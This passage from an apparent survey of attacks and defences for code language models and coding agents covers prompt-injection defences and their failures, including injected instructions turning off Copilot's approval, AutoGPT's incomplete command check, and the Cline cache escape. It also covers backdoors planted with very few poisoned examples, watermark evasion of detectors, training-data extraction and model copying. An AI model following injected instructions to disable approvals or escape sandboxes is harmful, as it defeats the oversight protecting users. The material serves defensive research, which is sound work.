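The simplest defence is an input filter, which looks for suspicious text before the model reads it. Maloyan and Namiot are highly critical of filters, citing tests of six detectors by Nasr and co-workers. The detectors' developers had reported that fewer than 12% of attacks got through, but between 78% and 93% did once the attackers adapted to the detector. Attackers can phrase an instruction in unlimited ways, while a filter can learn only from the phrasings it has seen.

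Small tests can make a scanner look better than it is. *SkillsMetric* (2026) mentions an earlier scanner for malicious skills that caught all 11 samples in its test. A scanner that catches only 76% of such skills would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 11. *SkillsMetric* used 266 samples of 16 types of attack to find out which ones a scanner misses.

Developers can also train the model to prioritise their instructions, then the user's, then outside content. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that this reduces attacks but does not eliminate them. Some training methods have cut attack success rates to about 2%, although one of these results applies only to unoptimised attacks.

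Permission limits restrict what an agent may do even if someone misleads it. Maloyan and Namiot favour this approach and recommend Meta's rule that an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrusted text, access sensitive data, and make changes or communicate externally. Cline's issue assistant did all three, since its environment also held a key to a paid service. Cline has said that any future assistant of this kind will have read-only access and be unable to run commands.

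Limits on what an agent can do fail when the check that enforces them is incomplete. Kim and colleagues describe how AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, checked only the first word of each line against its list of allowed commands, so a forbidden command could follow an allowed one on the same line. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports a flaw from September in how four major coding agents installed plugins. Marketplaces had tied each plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they received was that version.

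A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent's commands can reach only certain files and networks. It limits the damage from harmful instructions but doesn't stop the agent from following them. This protection depends on how well the environment is isolated. In the Cline incident, the issue assistant ran in a temporary environment that disappeared after each job, but the shared cache gave an attacker a way out.

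Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions. People who get too many requests stop reading them, and attackers can also interfere with the approval process. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025, that let injected instructions change the agent's settings and turn off approval. In AutoGPT, a web page could alter what the screen displayed, so the person might approve a command without seeing what it really was.

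Monitoring means recording what the agent does so that a person or another program can spot an attack. It can reveal a harmful sequence of steps even when each step looks harmless, but some of the damage may already be done by then.

In their abstract, Maloyan and Namiot say they examined 18 defences, but in their list of contributions they say 12. They conclude that most stop fewer than half of the attacks by skilled opponents who adapt, and that developers should combine several layers of defence instead of relying on a filter. A few defences have near-perfect results, such as an attack success rate below 1%, but Maloyan and Namiot caution that at least one of these has hardly been tested against attackers who knew about it.

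### What coding agents actually include

Kim and colleagues examined which defences three open-source coding agents had: OpenAI's Codex (version 0.53.0), Google's Gemini CLI (0.13.0) and OpenHands (0.59.0). They left out model training because they looked only at the software around the model. Sorted into the other five kinds, their findings are:

| Defence | Codex | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
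| Input filter | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Permission limits | Present: changing files outside certain folders needs approval | Partial: limits on file access and lists of allowed and banned commands | Present: separate agents get different tools |
| Sandbox | Present: commands run without network access by default | Left to the user | Left to the user |
| Human approval | Present | Present | Present for actions the model rates as high-risk |
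| Monitoring | Partial: keeps logs | Partial: keeps logs | Partial: keeps logs |

All three agents kept records that a person could read later, but none automatically checked for suspicious patterns. OpenHands also had a weakness that the table does not show. It relies on the model to rate the risk of each action, so injected text that misleads the model about what to do might also mislead it about the risk.

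The developers of all three coding agents chose to control what the agent does rather than what it reads. Kim and colleagues explain that coding agents usually work in folders their users trust. All three web-browsing agents in the same comparison had some form of input filter, because they read strangers' pages all the time. The distinction is less convincing when a programmer downloads a repository and opens it straight away, since the trusted folder then contains a stranger's files.

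The products change quickly, and these results apply only to the versions tested. Patches for AutoGPT show the same preference for controlling consequences. Kim and colleagues followed five vulnerabilities in it and found that every patch dealt with the harmful result, for instance by making a configuration file read-only. None stopped outside text from steering the model.

There is little evidence that specific defences work against specific attacks. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 660 links between attacks and defences. Researchers had tested 278 of these, and only 32 of those tested showed strong protection.

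### A malicious file in a repository

Suppose an attacker publishes a repository containing one malicious file. The same unchanged file could count as data poisoning, an adversarial input or prompt injection, depending mainly on when a model reads it.

| When the model reads the file | Kind of attack | How to remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Data poisoning | Repair or retrain the model |
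| When a search program adds it to a prompt | Retrieval poisoning | Delete the file from the collection |
| While working in the repository | Adversarial input or prompt injection | Delete the file |
| Never, because the computer runs it unread | Ordinary malware | Delete the file |

Deleting a malicious file after a model has trained on it does not remove its influence from the weights, and that influence can reach every user of the model. If an agent only opens the file during a task, it affects only that agent's work.

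Attacks through retrieval fall between data poisoning and attacks at the time of use. The attacker publishes a file and waits, as in poisoning, but the model's weights stay the same, and the file has an effect only when someone makes a matching request. Surveys that classify attacks by the attacker's position will group these with poisoning, while those that classify by the effect on the model will group them with attacks at the time of use. Truong-Le and colleagues avoid the choice by recording insertion and activation separately. In their data, 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval take effect when the agent later looks something up.

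The last row matters most for skills. As *PhantomSkill* (2026) explains, an agent usually sees only a skill's name and description at first and reads the detailed instructions when it needs them. It may then run an accompanying script without reading it. *MalSkillBench* accordingly separates malicious code in skills from malicious instructions. Training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't protect against a script the model hasn't read, whereas a sandbox can limit the damage from both.

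Adversarial inputs and prompt injections both reach the model while it is in use, so timing alone can't distinguish them. An adversarial input is code that leads the model to a wrong conclusion about a program, while a prompt injection is text that gives the model a new task. The false safety comments in Gadey and colleagues' examples are hard to classify because they contain no instructions but still encourage the model to copy the code below them.

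An attack can also persist across sessions, because many agents keep notes, instructions and settings in files that they read again later. An agent that reads a malicious file once may copy the file's instructions into its own notes, and deleting the original then no longer stops the attack.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how well an operating system can protect such files. Permissions either left the attacker another way to change the files or also blocked the agent's normal updates. The operating system can identify which program changed a file, but the same agent may make both harmful and ordinary changes to the same file, using the same kind of operation. Programs that looked for unusual changes either flagged much of the agent's normal activity or missed some types of attack. Protected backups restored every file the researchers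 had corrupted, but the user has to know which backup predates the attack, and loses whatever the agent has legitimately learned since that backup.

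## Extracting training data and copying the model

An attacker can also use a model to learn something secret, without making it misbehave. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular piece of code was in the training data. In data extraction, the attacker gets the model to repeat some of its training data. In model imitation, the attacker copies one of the model's skills by sending it many queries and training another model on the replies. The first two harm people whose code or personal details ended up in the training data, and the third harms the model's owner.

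### Was this code in the training data?

In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) describe membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a fresh example from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses which it was. Random guesses are right half the time, so the model leaks information only if the attacker can do clearly better.

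Most attackers calculate a score for the code and answer "yes" if it passes a threshold. One simple test is whether the model completes a snippet exactly as the original does. According to *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025), this misses many training examples, because a large model may write correct code that differs from the original. Another common score is perplexity, which is low when the model expected every token:

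$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is also low for routine code that any good model could predict, so attackers need something to compare it with. Some train "shadow models" on data they chose themselves, then use the outputs to train a classifier to distinguish code the models were trained on from code they weren't. The classifier in *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) uses the input, the true continuation and the model's own completion. But imitating a large commercial model is expensive, and small shadow models often behave differently from it. Other attackers make small changes to the code, as they would for an adversarial example, and measure how much the model's output changes, because it tends to change less for code the model was trained on.

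Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, used a method that needs no shadow models. They wanted to know which outputs of Codex, the model then behind GitHub Copilot, came from its training data. They first divided the outputs into likely members and likely non-members by perplexity. They then moved outputs one at a time from the second group to the first, and kept each move that increased the distance between the groups:

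$$D = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{y \in \text{members}} \phi(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_n}\sum_{y' \in \text{non-members}} \phi(y') \right\rVert$$

Here $n_m$ and $n_n$ are the sizes of the groups, and $\phi$ turns an output's perplexity scores into a point in space. The researchers tuned the method on 1,200 outputs from CodeParrot, a smaller model with public training data. The method let them discard about 20% of outputs while keeping most of the leaks, but the remaining outputs still needed other checks.

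*Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) presents the same attack, membership inference, as a way for code owners to detect unauthorised training on their code, and tests it on larger models, including StarCoder.

### Making a model repeat its training data

In a targeted extraction attack, the attacker gives the model the beginning of a training example and checks whether it produces the rest. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any training data the model produces.

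Niu and colleagues wrote prompts in which a programmer might enter personal details. About 8% of the prompts (43) produced personal information that the researchers could trace to GitHub. Some of it belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested targeted extraction with 1,000 Python snippets. CodeGen-Mono, with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of them exactly, while its 350-million-parameter version reproduced 10%. The larger model reproduced 69% of the dictionaries and similar lists of data but only 44% of the ordinary program logic. These rates can't be applied to the whole training set, because every snippet came from a file with at least five duplicates on GitHub, and the researchers kept only those that a related model had already completed correctly from a longer prompt.

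Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, turned to a newer model, StarCoder2, and to Java. The 15-billion-parameter version exactly reproduced the next 50 tokens of 54.9% of their pre-training samples, all of which had more than three duplicates. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 20,000 other Java files, the figure fell to 23.5%, but the model could now repeat some of the new files. The next table shows how often it did so, given the preceding 100 tokens:

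| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models leak more of their fine-tuning data, but their results support this only for code with more than three copies. For all other code, fine-tuning raised the extraction rate more in the 15-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one.

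The middle column shows that the model "repeated" 30% of the most duplicated samples before the researchers had trained it on them, so all such figures need to be interpreted with caution. Its earlier training data may have included the same passages, despite efforts to remove overlaps, or Java may be predictable enough for the model to produce them without having seen them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing training text is not evidence of memorisation unless researchers run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data.

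Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, made a comparison of this kind. They took open models at two points in training, before and after a stage that included the functions under test. They also looked for functions that a model had reproduced in different words. If $x$ is the original function, $x_T$ the later model's version and $x_R$ the earlier model's, they required

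$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_T) \geq 0.8, \qquad \text{SIM}_{\text{text}}(x, x_T) < 0.75, \qquad \text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_R) < 0.8$$

$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}$ is the share of test inputs on which two functions behave identically, and $\text{SIM}_{\text{text}}$ is a BLEU score. A coding agent wrote about ten inputs for each function and ran all three versions on them.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the later model reproduced values that the original author had set for particular cities, while the earlier model wrote something unrelated. A further 0.3% to 1.0% of functions leaked almost word for word. These rates are far below those Salerno and colleagues reported, partly because Meeus and colleagues didn't select duplicated code. Some matches may also reflect general improvement in the later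 models, since they had trained on much other code as well.

Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for closed commercial models. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, tested five GPT and DeepSeek models on programming tasks that involve personal data. From 6,000 test cases per model, they confirmed an average of 106 leaks for the GPT models and 80 for the DeepSeek models. They counted an item as a leak if a GitHub search for it returned 1 to 100 results and two people judged it to be real personal information.

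Ge and colleagues call their counts a lower bound, because the original files may have disappeared from GitHub. But chance matches could inflate the counts. Among the GPT models, dates of birth had the highest leak rate, and an invented date is much more likely than an invented email address to match a real one.

### Copying a skill

Copying everything a large model can do is usually too expensive for an attacker, who may need only one of its skills. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to copy three skills from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They sent it 2,000 requests to write code, 10,000 to translate Java into C# and 8,000 to summarise code, all based on public datasets. They discarded badly formed replies and used the rest to fine-tune CodeT5, which has 220 million parameters.

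They also trained CodeT5 on the public datasets' own answers, and on data from the same source as the test, which a real attacker would not have. The scores below use BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU, which also compares program structure, for code:

| Task | Original model | Copy | Trained on public answers | Trained on test-like data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 27.5 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 24.2 |
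| Translation | 69.2 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 84.3 |
| Summarisation | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 19.0 |

For writing and translating code, training on the original model's replies worked much better than training on the public answers. With just a hundred queries, the copy scored 42% higher at writing code than the model trained on public answers. The translation result depended on including worked examples in each query. Without them, the copy scored only 36.3.

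The copy's higher score in summarisation means little, because the original model lost points for writing longer summaries than the reference answers, and the copy barely beat the model trained on public answers. Neither metric tests whether code works.

Li, Wang and colleagues then used the copy in a second attack. They used its attention scores, which indicate how strongly it connects each token with the others, to find the parts of a program that most affected its summary. They changed those parts without changing the program's behaviour and sent the result to the original model. Of up to 90 candidates, 9.5% misled the original in all three attempts and another 4.8% in at least one. Two earlier methods that also preserve behaviour produced no example that worked every time. The sample is small, since 9.5% is eight or nine programs at most. Still, the experiment shows how an attacker with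 only query access can obtain a substitute model and examine its internals.

### Four kinds of defence

| Defence | What the defender does | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | Removes personal details and duplicates before training | Fewer secrets for the model to memorise |
| Checking outputs | Blocks or changes replies that resemble training data | Fewer leaks from a finished model |
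| Marking data | Plants a recognisable pattern in code before publishing it | Evidence that someone trained on the code |
| Marking models | Builds a pattern into everything a model writes | Evidence that text, or a copied model, came from this one |

Attempts to remove personal details miss some of them. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, found that removal reduced leaks from general language models but did not eliminate them.

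Salerno and colleagues' results suggest that removing duplicates should help a great deal, but the benefit depends on how the duplicates are found. Al-Kaswan and colleagues extracted 72.8% of their text samples from the largest ordinary Pythia model they tested and 71.8% from the version trained on deduplicated data. They suspect that Pythia's developers removed only duplicate files, which would leave passages such as licence notices that recur in many different files. Differently worded versions of the same logic are even harder to find. Meeus and colleagues' largest model reproduced some Python functions in different words, and these had 83 such near-duplicates on average, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. They recommend removing near-duplicates too, though they found only a correlation between near-duplicates and reproduction.

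Output filters that look for exact copies have the same weakness. Of the functions that Meeus and colleagues' largest model reproduced in behaviour, 92% differed too much from the original text for a text comparison to flag them. In *CodeIPPrompt*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried token filtering and fine-tuning to stop models from reproducing licensed code, and concluded that developers need better methods. Developers can also change how a model selects tokens. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which choosing at random among the most likely tokens, instead of searching for the most probable sequence, made membership inference much harder.

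A model's watermark can appear in its choice of words or in the form of its code. CodeIP, for example, shifts the probabilities of the next token and uses a grammar check to keep the code valid. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, but Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that owners could use statistical tests to prove it afterwards.

### A backdoor that protects its author

A dataset watermark is usually a backdoor that the owner plants in the code before publishing it, a practice Yang and colleagues call "poisoning for good". To check whether a suspect model was trained on the code, the owner queries the model with the trigger and counts how often the chosen response appears.

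Suppose models trained without the marked code give the response 1% of the time, and the suspect model gives it in 10 of 20 independent tests. The probability of at least ten such responses by chance is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 2 \times 10^{-15}.$$

The 1% rate is the weak point because clean models can have natural triggers. An owner who guesses this rate without measuring it on other models could accuse an innocent developer of copying.

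*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports limits in three earlier watermarks. CoProtector inserts fixed words that automatic detectors can easily find, and its verification rate differed by up to 40% between two datasets. CodeMark rewrites lines of code in an equivalent form, which is harder to notice, but only half of its checks succeeded in summarisation. It also can't mark requests in ordinary language, because they have no such equivalent form. ModMark works for summarisation but not for code generation.

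CodeGuard marks training data by replacing letters in important words with look-alikes from other alphabets and spreading the replacements out. All of its verification checks succeeded in both tasks, and ONION, a backdoor detector, found at most 7.8% of the marks. A developer might still remove the marks by converting the look-alikes back to ordinary letters before training.

Li, Zhang and colleagues judge a watermark by how well it evades ONION and spectral signatures, defences that other researchers built to catch attackers. A watermark that evades these defences better is therefore also a better way to hide a backdoor. A developer who filters training data for poison may also delete owners' watermarks unintentionally.

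Classifying by technique must group dataset watermarks with data poisoning, while classifying by purpose separates them from attacks that use the same mechanism and from the filters that remove them. Recording technique and purpose as separate facets avoids having to choose between the two. Even purpose depends on the point of view, since a developer with a valid licence may regard any planted behaviour as an attack.

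### Whether privacy belongs on the same map

Attacks on confidentiality are worth treating separately because they mostly harm people other than the model's user, and because a model can leak information even when all its answers are correct. Leaks can also happen without an attacker, as when a programmer receives someone else's licensed code without asking for it. Removing every backdoor and training the model to withstand attacks that rename variables may do nothing to prevent these leaks.

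The case for classifying these attacks together is that attackers have similar needs and methods. A membership inference attacker and someone making adversarial examples may both work through the same interface, want the same probability scores and face the same query limits. Both may also alter code slightly and observe how the model responds. Dataset watermarks and backdoors share a mechanism. Chen and colleagues left privacy out of their search, but they note that a copied model gives an attacker something close to white-box access.

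The second case is stronger for anyone assessing a real system, though researchers have tested few of these links on code models. Confidentiality can have its own branch under the attacker's goal, while access and technique use the same headings as for other attacks. Without that branch, the attack by Li, Wang and colleagues on text-davinci-003 would appear only as a black-box adversarial attack. The classification would omit the thousands of earlier queries the attacker used to make the copy, which give the owner the first chance to notice the attack.

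## Where attacks outnumber defences

By August 2024, Chen and colleagues had found more than four papers that attacked code language models for every one that defended them:

| Group | Papers | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks | 16 | Data poisoning 13; model poisoning 4 |
| Adversarial attacks | 40 | Black-box 33; white-box 7 |
| All attacks | 56 | |
| Backdoor defences | 4 | Before training 2; during training 1; after training 1 |
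| Adversarial defences | 9 | Input modification 5; model modification 1; additional models 3 |
| All defences | 13 | |

Some of these counts add up to more than the number of papers, because Chen and colleagues put a paper in every category it fits. Schuster and co-workers tested both data and model poisoning, so their paper counts under both, and the subcategories of backdoor attacks add up to 17. Attacks and defences total 69, although the survey has only 68 papers, six of which are empirical studies that belong to neither group.

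The main reason is that six papers present both an attack and a defence. Counting each paper once gives 50 with only attacks, seven with only defences, six with both and six empirical studies. The total of 69 is still one too high, apparently because Chen and colleagues include the paper on RADAR in their tables of attacks and defences but not in their list of papers by venue.

### From few papers to neglect

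Chen and colleagues conclude that research on defences is at an early stage. A reader might go further and infer that researchers have neglected defence and left code models exposed. That inference needs four premises:

- The survey found attack and defence papers equally well and sorted them correctly.
- One defence paper deals with about as much as one attack paper.
- Defences designed for other kinds of model do not protect code models.
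- Defence papers are rare because few researchers took an interest, and not because such papers are harder to write or publish.

Correcting the survey's doubtful classifications changes the ratio only a little. Three of the attack papers discussed earlier did not target code language models, and a fourth, by Awal and colleagues, attacked only conventional classifiers such as decision trees. Removing these four, counting Bielik and colleagues' method as a defence and dropping SVEN leaves 51 attack papers and 13 defence papers.

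Including the six empirical studies narrows the gap slightly more. Chen and colleagues label five of them as studies of attacks, but two of those five, by Hussain and co-workers, look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside a model, which is a defender's problem. If these two and a comparison of adversarial training methods count as defence work, the totals are 54 for attacks and 16 for defences, or about 3.4 to 1.

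The choice of survey matters far more. The tables in Yang and colleagues' survey cite 22 works on attacks with adversarial examples and 20 on defences against them, with four works in both groups. The two surveys are dated within a month of each other, so newer papers can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' search terms may explain part of it. Seven of the terms name a kind of attack and only two name a kind of defence, so the search could more easily miss work that makes a model robust but isn't presented as a defence.

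Both surveys show a shortage of backdoor defences, whereas only one shows a shortage of adversarial defences. Yang and colleagues cite nine works on poisoning attacks and nine on countermeasures, but seven papers appear in both groups. These seven tested existing defences against their own attacks, often to show that the attacks got through.

One defence can cover several attacks. A filter that looks for unusual training examples doesn't depend on a particular trigger, and KillBadCode found the poisoned examples from five different attacks. Yang and colleagues report that methods for detecting outliers have worked against both triggers and adversarial examples in code. If each of the four backdoor defences in the count stopped a different four of the 16 attacks, together they would stop them all.

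Tests of defences are usually too narrow to establish this. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of backdoor defences for all kinds of model, found that researchers typically test a defence against one to five attacks. Several defences may also cover the same few attacks, since researchers tested spectral signatures, CodeDetector and DeCE on triggers made of unused code. The review also notes that many defences applied before training rely on samples of poisoned data, which a developer would need for every attack they want to stop.

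A defence may also work against an attack only under the conditions in which it was tested. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) reports that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 (0.004%) were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that summarises code. Earlier studies of code models had not tested rates below 0.1%. In a dataset with so few poisoned examples, a filter with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate would flag about 18,000 clean examples along with 18 of the 20 poisoned ones.

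**Whether general defences carry over.** Many ideas do. Spectral signatures came from image research, and so did adversarial training, which has made code models more robust in many experiments. Yang and colleagues report that Gao and co-workers also checked an important part of its mathematical basis for code. Danskin's theorem concerns the worst alteration $x^*$ of a program, the one that most increases the model's error. When there is a single worst alteration, the theorem gives

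$$\nabla_\theta \max_{x' \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),\,y) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^*),\,y)$$

A developer who has found $x^*$ can therefore train on it directly and be sure of reducing the worst-case error if the step is small enough. It was not obvious that this would apply to code, where the possible alterations are discrete.

Backdoor detectors have carried over less well to code. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) warns that activation clustering and detectors that judge single tokens can break a program by removing or changing keywords, punctuation or parts of names. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods based on a model's internal representations have very high false positive rates on code. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, two such methods discarded most of the legitimate files and kept many of the poisoned ones.

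One study by Hussain and co-workers tested on code models a detection method that examines only a finished model's weights. Backdoors in some other models leave a recognisable pattern, called a trojan signature, in the weights of the final layer. The researchers did not find this pattern in poisoned versions of CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, even when they kept the pre-trained weights fixed during fine-tuning, which should have made it more obvious. Their other study, on CodeBERT alone, found no clear difference in the attention weights either, but poisoned inputs did produce a distinctive pattern in the model's internal activity. General defences adapted to code may still work, but defenders can't assume that an untested one does.

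**Whether attack papers are easier to write or publish.** A defence paper has to show that a model withstands attacks, ideally including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas an attack paper only has to show that a model fails. Chen and colleagues say finding weaknesses is often easier than preventing attacks because researchers still don't understand why these models behave as they do. Researchers also need an attack to test a defence, but they can test an attack on an undefended model. Nearly half of the 13 defence papers also present an attack, while only about a tenth of the attack papers present a defence. Some surplus of attacks would therefore exist even if researchers cared equally about both.

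There is little evidence on whether the publication process contributes to the gap. In Chen and colleagues' list, four of the 13 defence papers (31%) had appeared only as preprints, compared with nine of the 56 attack papers (16%). This is consistent with reviewers being harder on defences, but if two more of the defence papers had been formally published, the shares would be nearly equal. The list also can't include failed defences that nobody wrote up.

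The counts therefore show that researchers had published few defences designed for backdoors in code models by August 2024, but not that they had neglected the problem. The cause could be a lack of interest or the difficulty of the problem. Which one it is makes no difference to a developer who needs a defence, but it matters to a funder, because paying for more defence papers will help less if the main obstacle is that nobody understands the models well enough.

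### Interactions between risks

Yang and colleagues describe another kind of gap, which counting papers can't reveal. A defence against one attack may make a different attack easier. They collected findings of this sort from research on image models and looked for matching studies on code:

| Possible interaction | Images | Code, as of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples make poisoned data harder to notice | Yes | Listed as unstudied, but AFRAIDOOR does this |
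| Adversarial training protects against poisoning | Disputed | Unstudied |
| Adversarial training makes a model leak more | Yes | Unstudied |
| Outlier detection works against both triggers and adversarial examples | Yes | Yes |
| Outlier detection makes a model leak more | Yes | Unstudied |
| Adversarial examples help with membership inference | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning makes a model easier to fool with adversarial examples | Yes | Unstudied |
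| Poisoning makes a model leak more | Yes | Unstudied |
| Copying a model helps an attacker make adversarial examples | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive poisoning can defeat a watermark | Yes | Yes |
| Watermarking makes a model leak more | Yes | Unstudied |

Researchers had studied four of the 11 interactions for code and had not studied six. Yang and colleagues made a mistake about the remaining one, since they discuss AFRAIDOOR in their own chapter on poisoning.

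Researchers have disputed whether adversarial training also protects a model against poisoned data. One team argued that it should, because it makes the model rely less on accidental patterns. Another team then designed poisoned images around patterns that such a model still relies on, and these undermined the training. Poisoned examples of this kind can also destroy the robustness the developer was trying to create, which is one way poisoning makes adversarial examples more effective.

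The image results are less encouraging for privacy, because adversarially trained models were more vulnerable to membership inference, data extraction and copying. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. Removing outliers also has a side effect, known as the onion effect. Once the most easily exposed examples are gone, a new layer of examples becomes easy to expose.

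Adversarial training might make code models, too, harder to fool but also make them reveal more of their training data. This would matter to a company that trains a defect detector on its private code. A simple way to test for this tradeoff is to train two copies of a small model on the same data, one with adversarial training and one without, and run the same membership inference attack on both.

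The result for code models might differ from that for image models. Training on altered programs has sometimes improved code models' results on ordinary code, which suggests that it can reduce overfitting. If overfitting causes most of the leakage, this kind of adversarial training could make a code model leak less.

Later work may have filled some of these gaps. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on clean data to weaken a possible backdoor, but Salerno and colleagues found that fine-tuning exposes some of the new data. Their model had no known backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether one round of fine-tuning can remove a backdoor without exposing the clean data.

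### The position in late 2026

A brief search found no later count of code-model attacks and defences comparable to Chen and colleagues'. Individual papers show that work on both has continued.

New backdoor attacks on code models have appeared throughout 2026. *Poison with Style* came out in May. *AKRASIA* (2026), which targets code models that reason before they answer, came out in September, and *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) followed in October.

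Chen and colleagues' count leaves out at least seven backdoor defences for code models. Five of them are KillBadCode, EliBadCode, CodePurify, ScanNBT and semantic consensus decoding. The other two are a detector for unused code in training data, from *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, and a scanner that needs only query access to a model, from *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). The original count included four defences, so "few defences" describes 2024 better than it describes the present. Nobody can say whether the ratio of attacks to defences has changed, though, without an equally careful search for new attacks.

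For agents, by contrast, more papers introduce defences than attacks. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers published between 2023 and October 2025 and found 51 that introduced attacks and 60 that introduced defences. The other 17 did both or presented case studies. These counts don't measure how well agents are protected.

### Measuring coverage directly

The November 2026 review by Truong-Le and colleagues suggests that they are not. It lists far more safeguards than attacks (452 against 284), but the 660 links between them show how thin the evidence is:

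| Evidence for the link | Meaning | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | A source says the safeguard applies but gives no test against the attack | 382 | 57.9% |
| Limited | Protection is weak, indirect or depends heavily on assumptions | 139 | 21.1% |
| Partial | The safeguard reduces the harm but leaves important ways around it | 107 | 16.2% |
| Strong | The safeguard deals with the core of the attack, which then rarely succeeds | 32 | 4.8% |

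These figures put an upper limit on how many attacks have a well-tested answer. If $A$ is the set of attacks and $S$ the set of strong links, coverage is the share of attacks with at least one strong link:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\{a \in A : (a,d) \in S \text{ for some safeguard } d\}\right|}{|A|} \;\leq\; \frac{32}{284} \approx 11\%$$

The true figure is lower if several of the strong links concern the same attack. Likewise, the 278 tested links can cover at most 278 of the 284 attacks, so at least six attacks had no tested safeguard.

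Counting defences can mislead because a count doesn't measure how well they work. In AgentPoison, an attacker plants material in the collection that an agent searches. Researchers tested two defences against it. One filters out text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other rewords the agent's search queries. Truong-Le and colleagues rate both as limited.

Most of the safeguards also apply early in an attack. About 55% are meant to prevent an attack, 31% to detect one and 11% to limit the damage. Only 14 safeguards repair what an attacker has corrupted, and two help people respond afterwards, for example by keeping records and cancelling stolen credentials. The attack on Cline suggests that this last stage deserves more attention, because the intruder used a credential that should already have been invalid.

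Truong-Le and colleagues' figures are less exact than they look. Working separately, one coder recorded 412 safeguards and the other 218, with 172 in common. They agreed on the type of 69% of the shared safeguards (kappa 0.41), and the review's table of agreement has no figure for the strength ratings. Some of those 382 safeguards may also work well, since an untested link has not been shown to fail.

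The 11% limit can't be applied to code models, either, because the review covers agents of all kinds and leaves out adversarial examples that don't lead an agent to act. That excludes most attacks that rename variables to fool a defect detector. But the same method would work for code models, and some experiments already supply the data for it. Ye and colleagues tested four detectors against four kinds of trigger, which provides enough data for 16 links. The detectors usually missed triggers based on rare coding styles, so most of those links would probably count as limited.

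## Why results from different papers cannot be compared

Combining such links from several papers does not make sense because the papers differ on what counts as a successful attack, whether an altered program has to work, and who judges whether a person would notice the change.

### Rival definitions of success

For backdoors, Chen and colleagues define the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\left|\{C : M'(C') = y_{\text{target}} \text{ and } M(C) \neq y_{\text{target}}\}\right|}{\left|\{C\}\right|}$$

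Here $C$ is a clean input, $C'$ is the same input with the trigger, $M$ is a clean model and $M'$ is the poisoned one. An input can't count as a success if the clean model already gives the attacker's output for it, but it stays in the denominator. In Sun and colleagues' defect detection test, the clean model gave the attacker's verdict about 31% of the time and the poisoned model 99% of the time. The attack could therefore score at most about 69% by this formula. Chen and colleagues' description in words doesn't exclude such inputs, so the attack would score 99% under it.

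They also list a second "success rate", for attacks on models that write text. It is the product of two other measures:

$$R_d = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y, \text{ref}) - \text{BLEU}(y', \text{ref})}{\text{BLEU}(y, \text{ref})}, \qquad V_r = \frac{\text{altered programs that compile}}{\text{all altered programs}}, \qquad S_r = R_d \times V_r$$

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou et al., 2021), which introduced the renaming attack ACCENT, calculates an attack's success rate by multiplying relative degradation, $R_d$, by the valid rate, $V_r$. Relative degradation is the share of its BLEU score that a model loses under attack, and the valid rate is the share of altered programs that compile. ACCENT reduced one model's BLEU score on Java from 35.5 to 13.1, a relative degradation of 63.1%. Every altered program compiled, so the success rate was also 63.1%. This figure is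 the average loss of quality, not the share of attacks that succeeded.
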